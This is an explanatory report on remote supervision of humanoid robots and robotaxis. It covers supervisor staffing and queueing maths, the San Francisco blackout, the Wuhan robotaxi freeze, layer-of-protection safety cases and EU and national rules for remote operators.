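Other rules are moving faster but cover different topics. The first international standard for legged robots came out in 2026. *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (李, 2026) describes its tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles, which measure how well a robot walks rather than how safely it stops. On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including mechanical and electrical safety (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). The ministry is taking comments on the plans until 9 December, so the requirements are still to come.

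### Stopped in the wrong place

If the humanoid stops on its feet halfway down a staircase, it can't kneel or put its laundry basket anywhere safe, and nobody can get past. If a 70 kg robot falls from there, it releases up to another 2,060 joules over a 3-metre flight. Walking on to the landing might be the safest response to a minor fault, but the robot must not take another step if someone pressed the button because a toddler is sitting two steps below.

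A fire exit is just as bad a place to stop. On roads, stopped vehicles have already delayed emergency crews. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the minimal risk condition relies on the surroundings adapting to a stationary vehicle, which an ambulance crew can't always do. After a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance until first responders steered it out of the way by hand. In Hollywood, a food-delivery robot, which is closer in size to a humanoid, held up a fire engine.

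Tandon and colleagues conclude that vehicles need human help to get out of such positions. They want cars to understand police gestures and spoken instructions, and they see remote assistance and teleoperation as ways to relieve first responders of this work.

The incidents in Tandon and colleagues' table show that a stopped vehicle can be dangerous. They don't show how often, because nobody has counted the stops that prevented a crash, and Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the table is a small sample from inconsistent reports. Four of its 11 entries concern vehicles that moved when they should have stayed still. In the worst, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023 stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then dragged her underneath it as it tried to pull over. Moving a vehicle out of a bad stopping place can do more harm than leaving it there if whoever orders the move can't see what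 is under it.

The case for remote help is weaker than the case for help in general. Robotaxi companies already had remote staff when many of these incidents happened, and in Austin, people standing next to the car solved the problem. Tandon and colleagues themselves note that going through remote staff takes time and adds coordination steps for first responders, who may have only seconds to decide.

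Gestures would be quicker, but the technology isn't reliable enough yet. One cited system recognised traffic controllers' signals almost 97 percent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but under controlled conditions and with a limited set of gestures. Smoke or a crowd would make recognition harder. The machine also has to determine whether the person gesturing is authorised to direct it, which matters even more for a robot that a stranger could direct out of a building with a wave.

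Remote help should work for a humanoid that is balanced, can still walk and has minutes to spare. If it stopped because a leg motor failed, remote help can't get it walking again, and someone has to drag it. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, that takes a pull of about 150 newtons for a 30 kg robot, which most adults can manage. A 70 kg robot needs about 340 newtons and Digit 5 about 630, which probably means several people or a trolley. Makers should at least provide handles, and a joint release that a firefighter can find in the dark.

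It would be better still for a humanoid to avoid stopping on stairs or in doorways and fire exits. Before entering one, it could check its battery, its connection and the way ahead, just as careful drivers wait to enter a level crossing until there is room on the far side. This wouldn't prevent a stop caused by a sudden fault halfway through, but it would make stops in these places rarer. That matters most when many machines stop at once, as robotaxis did in San Francisco and Wuhan, and there aren't enough people to move them all.

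## What happens to supervision as fleets grow

A company with three robots can give each one its own supervisor, but with 1,000 robots it has to share supervisors, so a robot that needs help may have to wait until a supervisor is free. The wait depends on how often the robots need help, how long each problem takes to handle, and whether many problems come at once.

### How many robots one person can look after

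The number of robots that one person can look after is known as fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, present it alongside a measure of a robot's autonomy called neglect time, which is how long the robot can work before it needs attention. If a robot runs unaided for N minutes and then takes up H minutes of a person's time, it uses a share H/(N + H) of that person's attention. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

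fan-out = (N + H)/H = N/H + 1

The extra 1 is the robot that the person is helping while the others run. A robot that runs for 118 minutes and then needs two minutes of help has a fan-out of 118/2 + 1, or 60. A NEO that an Expert controls throughout a session never runs unaided, so its fan-out is 1.

Fan-out depends only on the ratio of N to H, so halving the handling time raises it exactly as much as doubling the time between problems. A company might find it easier to raise fan-out by improving its operators' screens than by improving its robots' policy.

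Handling time is hard to measure directly because the time someone spends thinking about a robot before touching the controls can't be timed with a stopwatch. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how long each robot stays active and how many robots a person can operate, then use the equation to calculate the effort each robot requires. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use a related idea, neglect tolerance, to work out how a robot's autonomy and interface design determine how much time a person has for other robots.

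Experiments suggest that the formula is too optimistic. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can run alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. If a robot can run for 20 minutes but its supervisor doesn't trust it and checks every five, the supervisor spends time on unnecessary checks. A supervisor who trusts the robot too much leaves it stuck. Either mistake keeps the team below the limit set by the robot's ability. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the paper's new model was more accurate.

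Robots that ask for help reduce this guesswork for the supervisor, but only when their software detects the problem. Even then, the formula assumes the next robot needs help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one.

### Why robots wait before the limit is reached

Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, each of which asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes two minutes on average. With a fan-out of 60, 17 supervisors can handle the average workload, but robots will sometimes have to wait because requests come at random. Five robots may ask in the same few seconds, and supervisors can't save up idle time from a minute earlier to help them.

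Standard queueing formulas give the approximate delays, assuming that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary widely around the average:

| People on duty | Share of requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | More than 80% | More than 2 minutes |
| 20 | About a third | 36 seconds |
| 25 | About 4% | 14 seconds |

With 20 people, about 6 percent of requests, or some 30 an hour, still wait more than a minute, even though each person is busy only 83 percent of the time. A one-minute wait is fine for a robot blocking a doorway, but it uses half of the longest time available to respond when oil has begun to smoke on a hob.

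Small teams do worse even with the same workload per person. If 10 people look after 500 robots, nearly half of the requests wait, for just over a minute on average. Dividing a large team by skill has a similar effect. Waymo matches each request only with an agent certified for that type, according to its letter in the file that opens with Interiano's. This should reduce mistakes, but it can leave a car waiting while agents with other certificates are free.

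These calculations assume that robots need help independently of one another. If a power cut doubles the rate at which the 1,000 robots request help, 1,000 requests arrive each hour. The 20 people can handle only 600, so the backlog starts to grow by 400 an hour. Growth slows as more robots wait, because a waiting robot can't make another request. The queue levels off when about 400 robots are waiting, and each new request then takes 40 minutes to reach a person. Once the request rate returns to normal, the 20 people need a little over two hours to clear the queue.

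### Waymo's staffing

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This ratio shows how many agents Waymo chose to have available. It doesn't measure fan-out, the number of cars one agent can handle, because some cars are parked at any given time and the agents may not be working at their limit.

Waymo treats the ratio as confidential, although its letter to Senator Markey includes both numbers needed to estimate it. Its representatives again declined to give the ratio at a San Francisco hearing on 2 March, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA).

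*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reported that the fleet had grown to 4,000 cars by October 2026 and that Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. To manage with 70, Waymo would have to cut the agents' work per car by 85 percent. The company wrote to the senator that software improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile and that it expects this to continue. Without the request rates, outsiders can't tell whether a cut that large is realistic.

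Even fewer people are available for emergencies. At Waymo, only the Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States, handles collisions and towing. These jobs take much longer than answering a question about a lane, and a storm could cause several of them at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. They had worked well in smaller outages.

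According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, traffic signals began to fail around noon, and the cars drove without notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more confirmation requests than usual. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and sent the cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed most of the service the next day.

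Stopping the service didn't immediately clear the streets. City staff identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. In seven incidents, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, in one case for 41 minutes.

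Three incidents affected the fire department:

- At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way. They had to move it to make room for other crews.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car blocked Grant Avenue as a fire crew was heading to a building fire. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

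The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than usual that day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself. Six months earlier, during another emergency, dispatchers had called the hotline five times and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

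Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stoppages and 829 cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some cars must have stopped more than once. San Francisco's transportation authority mistakenly describes the stoppages as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The regulator counts a stoppage when a car stands for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo argues that its total also includes ordinary traffic jams, because only a manual review of each event could show in every case whether help was necessary.

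More than 96 percent of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, though Waymo notes that its retrievals included cars parked out of the way of traffic. Even a low share of serious cases can be a lot of work for a city, since 63 retrievals at half an hour each would keep ten crews busy for more than three hours.

### Whether Waymo had too few people

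Waymo says requests came in faster than its agents could handle them. That probably explains much of what happened that evening, but not the car at the substation, which was in the firefighters' way almost three hours before the surge.

The public numbers also make a simple staff shortage a somewhat puzzling explanation. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If all those crossings had happened between noon and 6 p.m., they would have averaged about 1,200 an hour. Even if each had taken a minute of an agent's time, about 20 agents could have handled them. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 on duty. It might have had fewer in December, its agents were also serving other cities, and the requests were concentrated in the early evening. But it also seems possible that the company managed the queue badly.

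Smith raised this possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* within days of the blackout. He had seen driverless-vehicle companies with inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many for the available staff, and he warned that delays could then grow beyond what the shortage alone would cause. Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking one another. If car A can't move until car B does, an agent who answers A first wastes the call. A system that treats each car separately won't put the requests in the right order, and the blocked cars may keep sending new ones.

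Smith suggested other explanations, such as cars rejecting the agents' advice. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits the queueing explanation better, though it doesn't show whether the main problem was too few agents or how their work was organised.

The same surge also affected dispatchers trying to move a blocked ambulance. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the rush of assistance requests had delayed its answers on the hotline. A company can prevent this by reserving staff for emergency calls, even if they have nothing to do on most days.

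Waymo has since made two changes to its remote assistance. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so they can act before a backlog builds up. Staff can also mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Marking a region is likely to help much more than adding a few agents would, because one decision replaces hundreds of separate answers, but a mistake in that decision also affects hundreds of cars.

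The company also promised more training for its hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It didn't tell the city when it would increase its capacity. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to expand its staff and be able to bring in many more people in an emergency. He contrasted the 50 minutes the city had spent on hold with the 30 seconds a new state law allows.

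### Wuhan and the failure of a shared system

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service froze in Wuhan, China. When that many cars freeze together, the most likely cause is a fault in something they all depend on, such as a server, a network or a software release. In San Francisco, by contrast, Waymo's driving system kept working and most of the stopped cars later drove on.

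The difference determines whether more supervisors would help. If 100 cars each need two minutes of remote help, 20 free supervisors can clear the queue in ten minutes. But if the failed system also connects supervisors to the cars, 2,000 supervisors could do no more than 20, and somebody has to walk or drive to each car.

| | Too few people | Failed shared system |
|---|---|---|
| How it develops | Requests pile up, and robots wait for longer and longer | Many robots stop at about the same time |
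| Whether more supervisors help | Yes | Only once the system works again |
| What limits the harm | Spare staff, fewer questions, fewer robots at work | Robots that can reach a safe state alone, separate backup systems, gradual software releases |

One event can cause both problems. The San Francisco blackout cut power to Waymo's own facilities, so the company began recalling cars at about 3 p.m. Smith pointed out that if the mobile network had also failed, the cars could not have received any advice.

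A failure that stops many robots at once can also create a staffing problem once engineers fix it. Suppose a server fault stops 10,000 home robots, and every one sends a help request when the server restarts. If 50 people handled the requests and each robot took two minutes, the last household would wait more than six and a half hours. The company could restart the robots in groups and let those standing safely with empty hands resume without a person. It would still have to find the few that are holding a knife or blocking a staircase, which is difficult if the robots didn't record their condition before losing contact.

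Humanoids may depend on more shared systems than robotaxis do. Some rely on a policy that runs on a distant server, and if a company adds a heartbeat signal from the supervisor's desk, a fault at the operations centre could stop the whole fleet. False stops caused by poor radio links are spread over the day, but a server failure would affect many robots at once. Some would be on stairs or lifting something, and would need to finish the step or put down the load without outside help.

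### What humanoid fleets would need

Few humanoid makers have had to face these problems, because their fleets are still small. But Agility wants to make 500 humanoids safe, not just one, according to Koetsier's headline. 1X has taken orders for 10,000 NEOs.

The staff a fleet needs depends mostly on how long its robots can run unaided. If a robot failed about every 25 minutes, as in the earlier estimate for Google DeepMind's car-parts task, and each failure took a person two minutes to fix, the fan-out would be 25/2 + 1, or about 13. A fleet of 500 such robots would need at least 37 people at any time. If each robot needed help once every two hours, the fleet would need at least nine.

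One Telexistence worker in Manila could keep up with 50 robots, at two minutes per recovery, only if each robot ran for about 98 minutes between problems. The interval would have to be longer to allow for several robots failing close together. This ratio would be riskier in kitchens, where a robot can't always wait as safely as in a stockroom.

A person who supervises many robots also takes longer to deal with each problem, because they have to understand a new scene every time. In the off-road trials, this took 162 seconds when the vehicle gave no reason for its request. If that time is added to the two minutes of handling in the queue example, fan-out falls from 60 to about 25, and the 1,000 robots need at least 40 people instead of 17. A robot that explains its problem clearly therefore reduces the number of people needed as well as the time each problem takes.

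A company's supervision bill follows directly from fan-out. If a supervisor costs an employer $25 an hour, an illustrative figure, the cost for each hour that a robot runs is:

| Arrangement | Robots per person | Cost per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous teleoperation | 1 | $25.00 |
| A failure every 25 minutes, two minutes to fix | 13 | About $1.90 |
| 20 people for 1,000 robots | 50 | $0.50 |
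| 17 people for 1,000 robots | 59 | $0.43 |

The last two rows differ by only about 7 cents. For that money, the average wait falls from more than two minutes to 36 seconds, and far fewer requests wait at all. Going up to 25 people adds another 12 or 13 cents and almost eliminates waiting on a normal day. Spare staff cost little once each person covers dozens of robots, so a company saves little by cutting them to the minimum.

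NEO's Expert sessions are at the expensive end. At $25 an hour, the robot's $499 monthly rent would pay for about 20 hours of an Expert's time, or 40 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. The $20,000 purchase price would pay for 800 hours, or a little over two years at an hour a day. NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt in The Wall Street Journal's test, and at that speed each shirt would cost about 83 cents in labour.

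If 10,000 owners each booked an hour a day, 1X would need more than 1,400 Experts each working seven hours a day, plus others to cover weekends and holidays. If a fifth of the owners wanted the same hour in the evening, it would need 2,000 at once. The company can limit this demand by offering only the times it can staff. But it can't schedule emergencies, such as a robot getting stuck with a pan in its hand, so it needs separate staff for those besides the Experts who do booked chores like folding laundry.

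The high cost gives 1X a strong reason to make NEO more autonomous. A company could also be tempted to hire cheaper operators abroad, assign each one several homes, or end sessions before the robot has put everything away. Moving operators farther away would probably lengthen the delay in controlling the arms, and an operator whose own hand movements control the robot's hands can't control two robots at once.

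### Whether better policies solve the problem

The companies answer most of these concerns by saying that better software will need less help, and there is good evidence that it does. Waymo reports fewer requests per mile, and one or two rounds of training on operators' corrections greatly raised the success rate of the HELP system's robots. If robots need help a tenth as often, the same staff can in principle look after ten times as many.

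But the easy problems are likely to disappear first. Suppose 90 percent of requests take one minute and the other 10 percent take 11, which gives the two-minute average of the earlier example. If a better policy eliminates every easy request, the 1,000 robots make 50 requests an hour instead of 500, yet the work falls by only 45 percent because each remaining request takes 11 minutes.

Waits would also get longer. With the reduced workload, 11 people would be as busy as 20 were before. A request that has to wait would wait about six minutes on average instead of 36 seconds, because the requests ahead of it would all take a long time to resolve. The company would have a more capable fleet and a smaller wage bill, but its robots would get slower help with their most difficult problems. It could avoid this by keeping some of the people it no longer needs for routine work.

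Operators may also get less practice. If one kind of emergency happens once a month across the fleet and 50 people share the work, each sees it about once every four years. Frequent easy requests at least keep people familiar with the controls and how the robots behave. The studies of people monitoring automation suggest that a supervisor who rarely does anything may also be less alert.

Companies can replace some of this practice with training. Waymo's agents work through playbacks of real events and must recertify every six months. When May Mobility finds that an agent could have handled a real event better, it builds a simulation of that event. Pilots practise engine failures in much the same way, so operators don't need frequent real emergencies to stay competent. However, a simulator can only cover events that somebody has thought of or recorded, and the San Francisco blackout tested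 the whole organisation more than any one agent's skill.

Removing requests can also create new risks if the robot isn't ready to decide alone. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that treats every dark signal as a four-way stop could respond incorrectly there. In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls, one of them meant to improve how its cars handle intersections with manual traffic control (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Nothing published links this recall to the changes made after the blackout, but it shows that some scenes where a confirmation would be useful were still difficult almost a year later.

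Better policies seem likely to solve the problem of staffing for routine requests in warehouses, where each robot repeats a few tasks, and to reduce it in homes. They help less with events that affect many robots at once. A robot that asks for help once a month on normal days may ask every few minutes during a blackout, and so may every other robot in the neighbourhood, because they all run the same policy. Average request rates are therefore a poor guide to peak demand. To estimate that peak, a company could simulate a blackout or a burst water main across a whole city and count how many robots ask for help in the same ten minutes.

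If robots need more help than the remote staff can give, the company can have fewer robots working. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, brings in more people, moves sessions to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. A humanoid company could pause new chores when the queue for help reaches a set length, starting with those that need a quick response if they go wrong. A robot about to turn on the hob would wait, for example, while one folding towels could carry on. This works only if the company acts early, because a robot that is already frying something can't simply be taken out of service.

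## How far a safety case can rely on a remote supervisor

Before a company lets a robot fry food in a home, it should be able to explain why the household will be safe when every supervisor is busy. Engineers set out this explanation in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. They start with a main claim, such as "this humanoid can safely carry hot drinks in a home without children", and split it into narrower claims until a test, a calculation or an operating record can support each one. A drop test might support the claim that the gripper keeps hold of a mug when the power fails. A claim that a remote supervisor will stop the robot before it walks off the top of a staircase needs evidence too.

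Engineers give the supervisor credit when they lower the calculated risk because they expect the supervisor to act. If they assume the supervisor prevents nine out of ten accidents, the calculated risk falls by a factor of ten. The maker can then use a policy that fails ten times as often without raising the calculated risk above what it would be with no supervisor. But if the supervisor prevents only half of the accidents, the true risk is five times the figure in the safety case.

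### How chemical plants count a person

Chemical plants have relied on people answering alarms for decades, and their engineers have a method for deciding how much credit those people deserve. Layer-of-protection analysis, or LOPA, takes the rate at which a dangerous event would begin, f₀, and multiplies it by the probability that each layer of protection fails when needed:

f = f₀ × P₁ × P₂ × P₃ …

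Suppose the level control on a tank fails once in ten years, an operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic cut-off fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows about once in 10,000 years. If that is more often than the company has decided to tolerate, the engineers add or improve a layer.

Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, lets a company count an alarm that an operator answers as a low-integrity safety function if the company claims that it reduces risk by a factor of no more than ten (*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*). A company that claims more must treat the arrangement as a safety instrumented system and meet the much stricter demands of IEC 61511, the process industry's functional safety standard. In other guidance, HSE estimates that operators fail to act about one time in ten typically and one time in 100 at best, and asks for alarm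 equipment of matching reliability. According to the regulator's laboratory (HSL, 2016), IEC 61511 gives little or no help with fitting human factors into layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

*LOPA and Human Factors* (2010) sets conditions even for the factor of ten. The company must train operators on each alarm response by having them demonstrate it, and repeat the check at least once a year. It must also show that they respond fast enough, and keep records that justify the error rate it assumes. The operator must be physically able to carry out the response, and will almost always be busy with something else when the alarm sounds. Fatigue can cancel the benefit of these measures. After two weeks of heavy overtime, error rates can rise 10 to 20 times, according to the same paper. An excellent operator who normally fails one time in 100 would then fail one time in ten, or one in five.

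The multiplication also works only if the layers fail independently. The conference paper *LOPA* warns that the method looks simple and can mislead people into thinking they have reduced a risk enough. A robot's collision detector and its remote supervisor, for example, may depend on the same camera. If each fails 10 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 100. But if a dirty lens causes half of each one's failures, both fail about one time in 19.

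### Whether today's supervisors would qualify

A humanoid's supervisor could fail to prevent harm because the robot never raised an alarm, because everyone was busy, or because the person who saw the alarm didn't act. Earlier sections gave a rough figure for each. One failure detector missed 12 percent of a policy's failures, 6 percent of requests waited more than a minute in the example with 20 people and 1,000 robots, and volunteers ignored 8 percent of explicit requests for help. If all three applied to a hazard that leaves one minute to respond, supervision would work 0.88 × 0.94 × 0.92, or 76 percent, of the time, reducing risk by a factor of about four. The figures come from unrelated settings, so the result is only an illustration, but it shows how easily supervision can fall short of a tenfold risk reduction even when each part works reasonably well.

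None of the humanoid and warehouse arrangements described earlier could claim that factor on public evidence:

| Arrangement | Clear alarm | Enough time | Training and tests | Credit for preventing injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO, booked session | None described; the Expert has to notice the hazard | Only for slow hazards | No published safety drills | None |
| NEO, between sessions | Nobody at 1X to receive one, as far as its description goes | Depends on whether the owner is looking | Owner probably untrained | None |
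| Digit in a separated zone | A sensor stops the robot without waiting for a person | Not needed | Matters mainly for restarting the robot | None needed at the boundary |
| Telexistence robots, watched from Manila | A worker monitors about 50 robots | Too little to catch a falling can | No published safety drills | None |

Robotaxi companies come closer on training. Waymo, for example, requires regular recertification. Yet the companies with the best-documented training also say their vehicles' safety doesn't depend on it.

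Humanoid makers could gather the missing evidence fairly cheaply for slow hazards, such as a pan left on a hob. A company could stage unannounced emergencies, including some at the end of a night shift, and count how often the supervisor makes the situation safe in time. If 29 drills in a row succeed, the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in ten. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 would take 299 successes in a row. The drills would also have to test the robot's own alarm, since the supervisor can't help if it fails to go off.

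### Safe if nobody answers

Aurora's safety case doesn't have to rely on a remote supervisor answering every request, because Aurora requires that a missed request not affect the truck's safety, as Interiano sets out. Nor does it have to estimate how likely a request is to be missed because of a network failure, a long queue or someone asleep at the desk. It has to show that the truck can always pull over safely, which engineers can test without involving the control room.

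If the remote supervisor is part of the safety function, the safety case has to cover the alarm, the network, the number of people on duty, their training and their fatigue, and any change to the shift plan could invalidate it. Brettin and colleagues would rely instead on the vehicle's own ability to stop. They report that how to treat the connection in such a safety case is still an open research question.

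A company can end up with the second design without intending to. Tesla told Senator Markey that its cars are designed to drive safely without remote help, but it also lets operators take direct control as a last resort. If a car is stuck somewhere dangerous and only the operator can move it, the operator is performing a safety function. The same is true of Waymo's prompt for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane.

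Aurora's requirement covers a supervisor who doesn't reply, but a wrong reply can be worse, as it was for the Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus in Austin. Aurora says separately that its trucks wouldn't accept an unsafe recommendation. A reviewer could test any design by asking, at every point where the robot consults a person, what happens if the reply never comes, comes a minute late or is wrong. If someone could get hurt in any of these cases, the supervisor is part of the safety function, and the maker has to justify relying on the supervisor in the safety case.

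### Allocating the risk of a swinging arm

Suppose a humanoid's policy produces four arm swings a year that would hit anyone within reach, and its maker tolerates one serious injury in 10,000 robot-years. The layers of protection together must then reduce the risk by a factor of 40,000. The figures are illustrative, but they show how to allocate that reduction among the layers.

| Layer | What it does | Reduction in a warehouse | Reduction in a home |
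|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers and distance | Keep people out of reach | 1,000 | 10, because people are often in another room |
| Force limits | Padding and weak motors make most blows minor | 10 | 10 |
| Safety layer | Stops the arm when a sensor detects someone close | 100 | 100 |
| Remote supervisor | Presses stop | 1 | 1 |
| **All layers** | | **1,000,000** | **10,000** |
| **Serious injuries** | | **One in 250,000 robot-years** | **One in 2,500 robot-years** |

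The supervisor gets a factor of 1, meaning no credit, because a fast arm can move half a metre before a remote person reacts. The warehouse robot still meets the target easily, but the home robot misses it by a factor of four, and a fleet of 10,000 home robots would seriously injure about four people a year.

If the maker credited the supervisor with the customary tenfold reduction in injuries, the home robot would appear to injure someone only once in 25,000 robot-years and would pass, even though the robot itself hadn't changed. The maker could instead meet the target by slowing the arm whenever someone is near. Halving the arm's speed cuts the energy of a blow to a quarter, though injuries might not fall as much.

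The warehouse result also assumes that the boundary protection and the safety layer fail independently. If the same scanner monitors the boundary and triggers the safety layer, one broken scanner disables both. The engineers then can't multiply by 100, and the warehouse robot does no better than the home robot.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law largely favours Aurora's approach. The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive that assumed a moving machine had a driver or operator. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, counts the treatment of robot autonomy among the regulation's central features. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The EU's recent delays to its AI rules did not change that date, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

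The Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as a machine whose essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. Such a machine must operate in a protected enclosure, detect people, domestic animals and obstacles near it, or do both. Where remote supervision is relevant, the Regulation limits it closely:

- The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state.
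- These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movements and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational.
- The machine has to alert the supervisor to dangerous situations, including impending ones, that need intervention.
- The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.
- The control system has to perform the safety functions by itself, even when it is carrying out a supervisor's order.

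The Regulation defines a supervisory function as non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information and alerts, so an "active" function probably doesn't require somebody to watch at every moment. The Regulation also sets no maximum response time and no limit on how many machines one supervisor may cover.

An Expert who folds laundry through NEO does far more than these commands allow. That person would probably count as a driver under the Regulation, whose definition includes someone who guides a machine by remote control. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, a safety-related part develops a fault, or no validation signal arrives within a set time. The last condition amounts to a heartbeat signal monitored by a watchdog timer. An immediate stop is awkward for a humanoid on a staircase, and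 its maker would presumably have to argue that a controlled crouch satisfies the rule.

Makers have little technical guidance on how to comply. A trade guide summarised by Le Fil Robotique in September 2026 reported that none of five ISO texts meant to cover the safety of humanoids and legged robots, including ISO 25785-1, had been published. The rules for AI are also incomplete. A law that took effect in July 2026 moves the EU's requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation, but the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Regulation's basic safety requirements apply in the meantime.

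The limits on remote supervisors may not apply in a home. The law firm SKW Schwarz writes that humanoids generally count as machinery. However, the Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A wifi-connected robot sold to fold laundry could plausibly fit that description. If it does, the limits don't apply, and the maker has to rely on more general product-safety law.

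### Rules for remote operators of vehicles

Road law is more specific about who supervises. Since 2021, Germany has required driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle must still reach a minimal risk condition on its own if the radio link breaks. A separate German regulation has allowed remote driving in approved areas since December 2025.

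In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed operator for journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it. The operator, normally a company, has general responsibility for detecting problems during the journey and responding to them. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

Zoox's letter, in the file that opens with Interiano's, cites a California rule on training remote operators. Nuro writes that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits.

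The United States had no federal standards for remote operators when Senator Markey's office (2026) published its findings on 31 March. Markey asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and announced that he was working on a bill covering where operators work, their qualifications, network delay and reporting. However, the regulator has granted at least one company, Zoox, an exemption that expressly permits its remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

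Aurora and Waymo also follow the voluntary best practice that AVSC published in 2023. As Aurora describes it, the document limits remote assistants to information and advice, and covers their training and how they should respond to a triggering event. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against the best practice, spent several days at one of Waymo's centres, and confirmed that Waymo followed it. Such an audit is useful evidence about procedures, but an agent can still give a wrong answer, as the agent in Austin did the following January.

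These road rules don't apply to a humanoid in a kitchen, and the Machinery Regulation may not either. None of them specifies how quickly a remote supervisor must respond when the robot reports a pan on the hob, how many homes one person may supervise at night, or what training someone needs before remotely moving a robot's arms near a child. The AVSC document would also be a poor model for teleoperation, because it assumes a machine that can reject bad advice and continue on its own.

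### Whether supervisors protect the public or the company

Supporters of remote oversight argue that new robots will meet situations nobody prepared them for, and that a person can often make sense of these when software can't. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million autonomous miles it had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. Remote agents were part of that operation, so the record is at least consistent with their being useful. Motional uses its agents' decisions as training data so that its cars will need less help later. Shelton, the Agility co-founder, told senators that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data", that safety often lags behind technical ability, and that companies should gain experience in controlled environments first.

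Critics see remote supervision as a way to sell unfinished machines. Senator Markey accuses driverless-vehicle companies of promising to eliminate human error while depending on human help they won't quantify. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that he also sees risks to privacy and national security. The swinging-arm example supports part of this criticism, since a maker that claimed an undeserved factor of ten for supervision could sell a robot that misses its own safety target.

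The critics' other worry is that operators will take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the responsibility because she had been looking away from the road, but Uber had also given one person the job of watching a car that rarely required intervention, which is a task people do badly.

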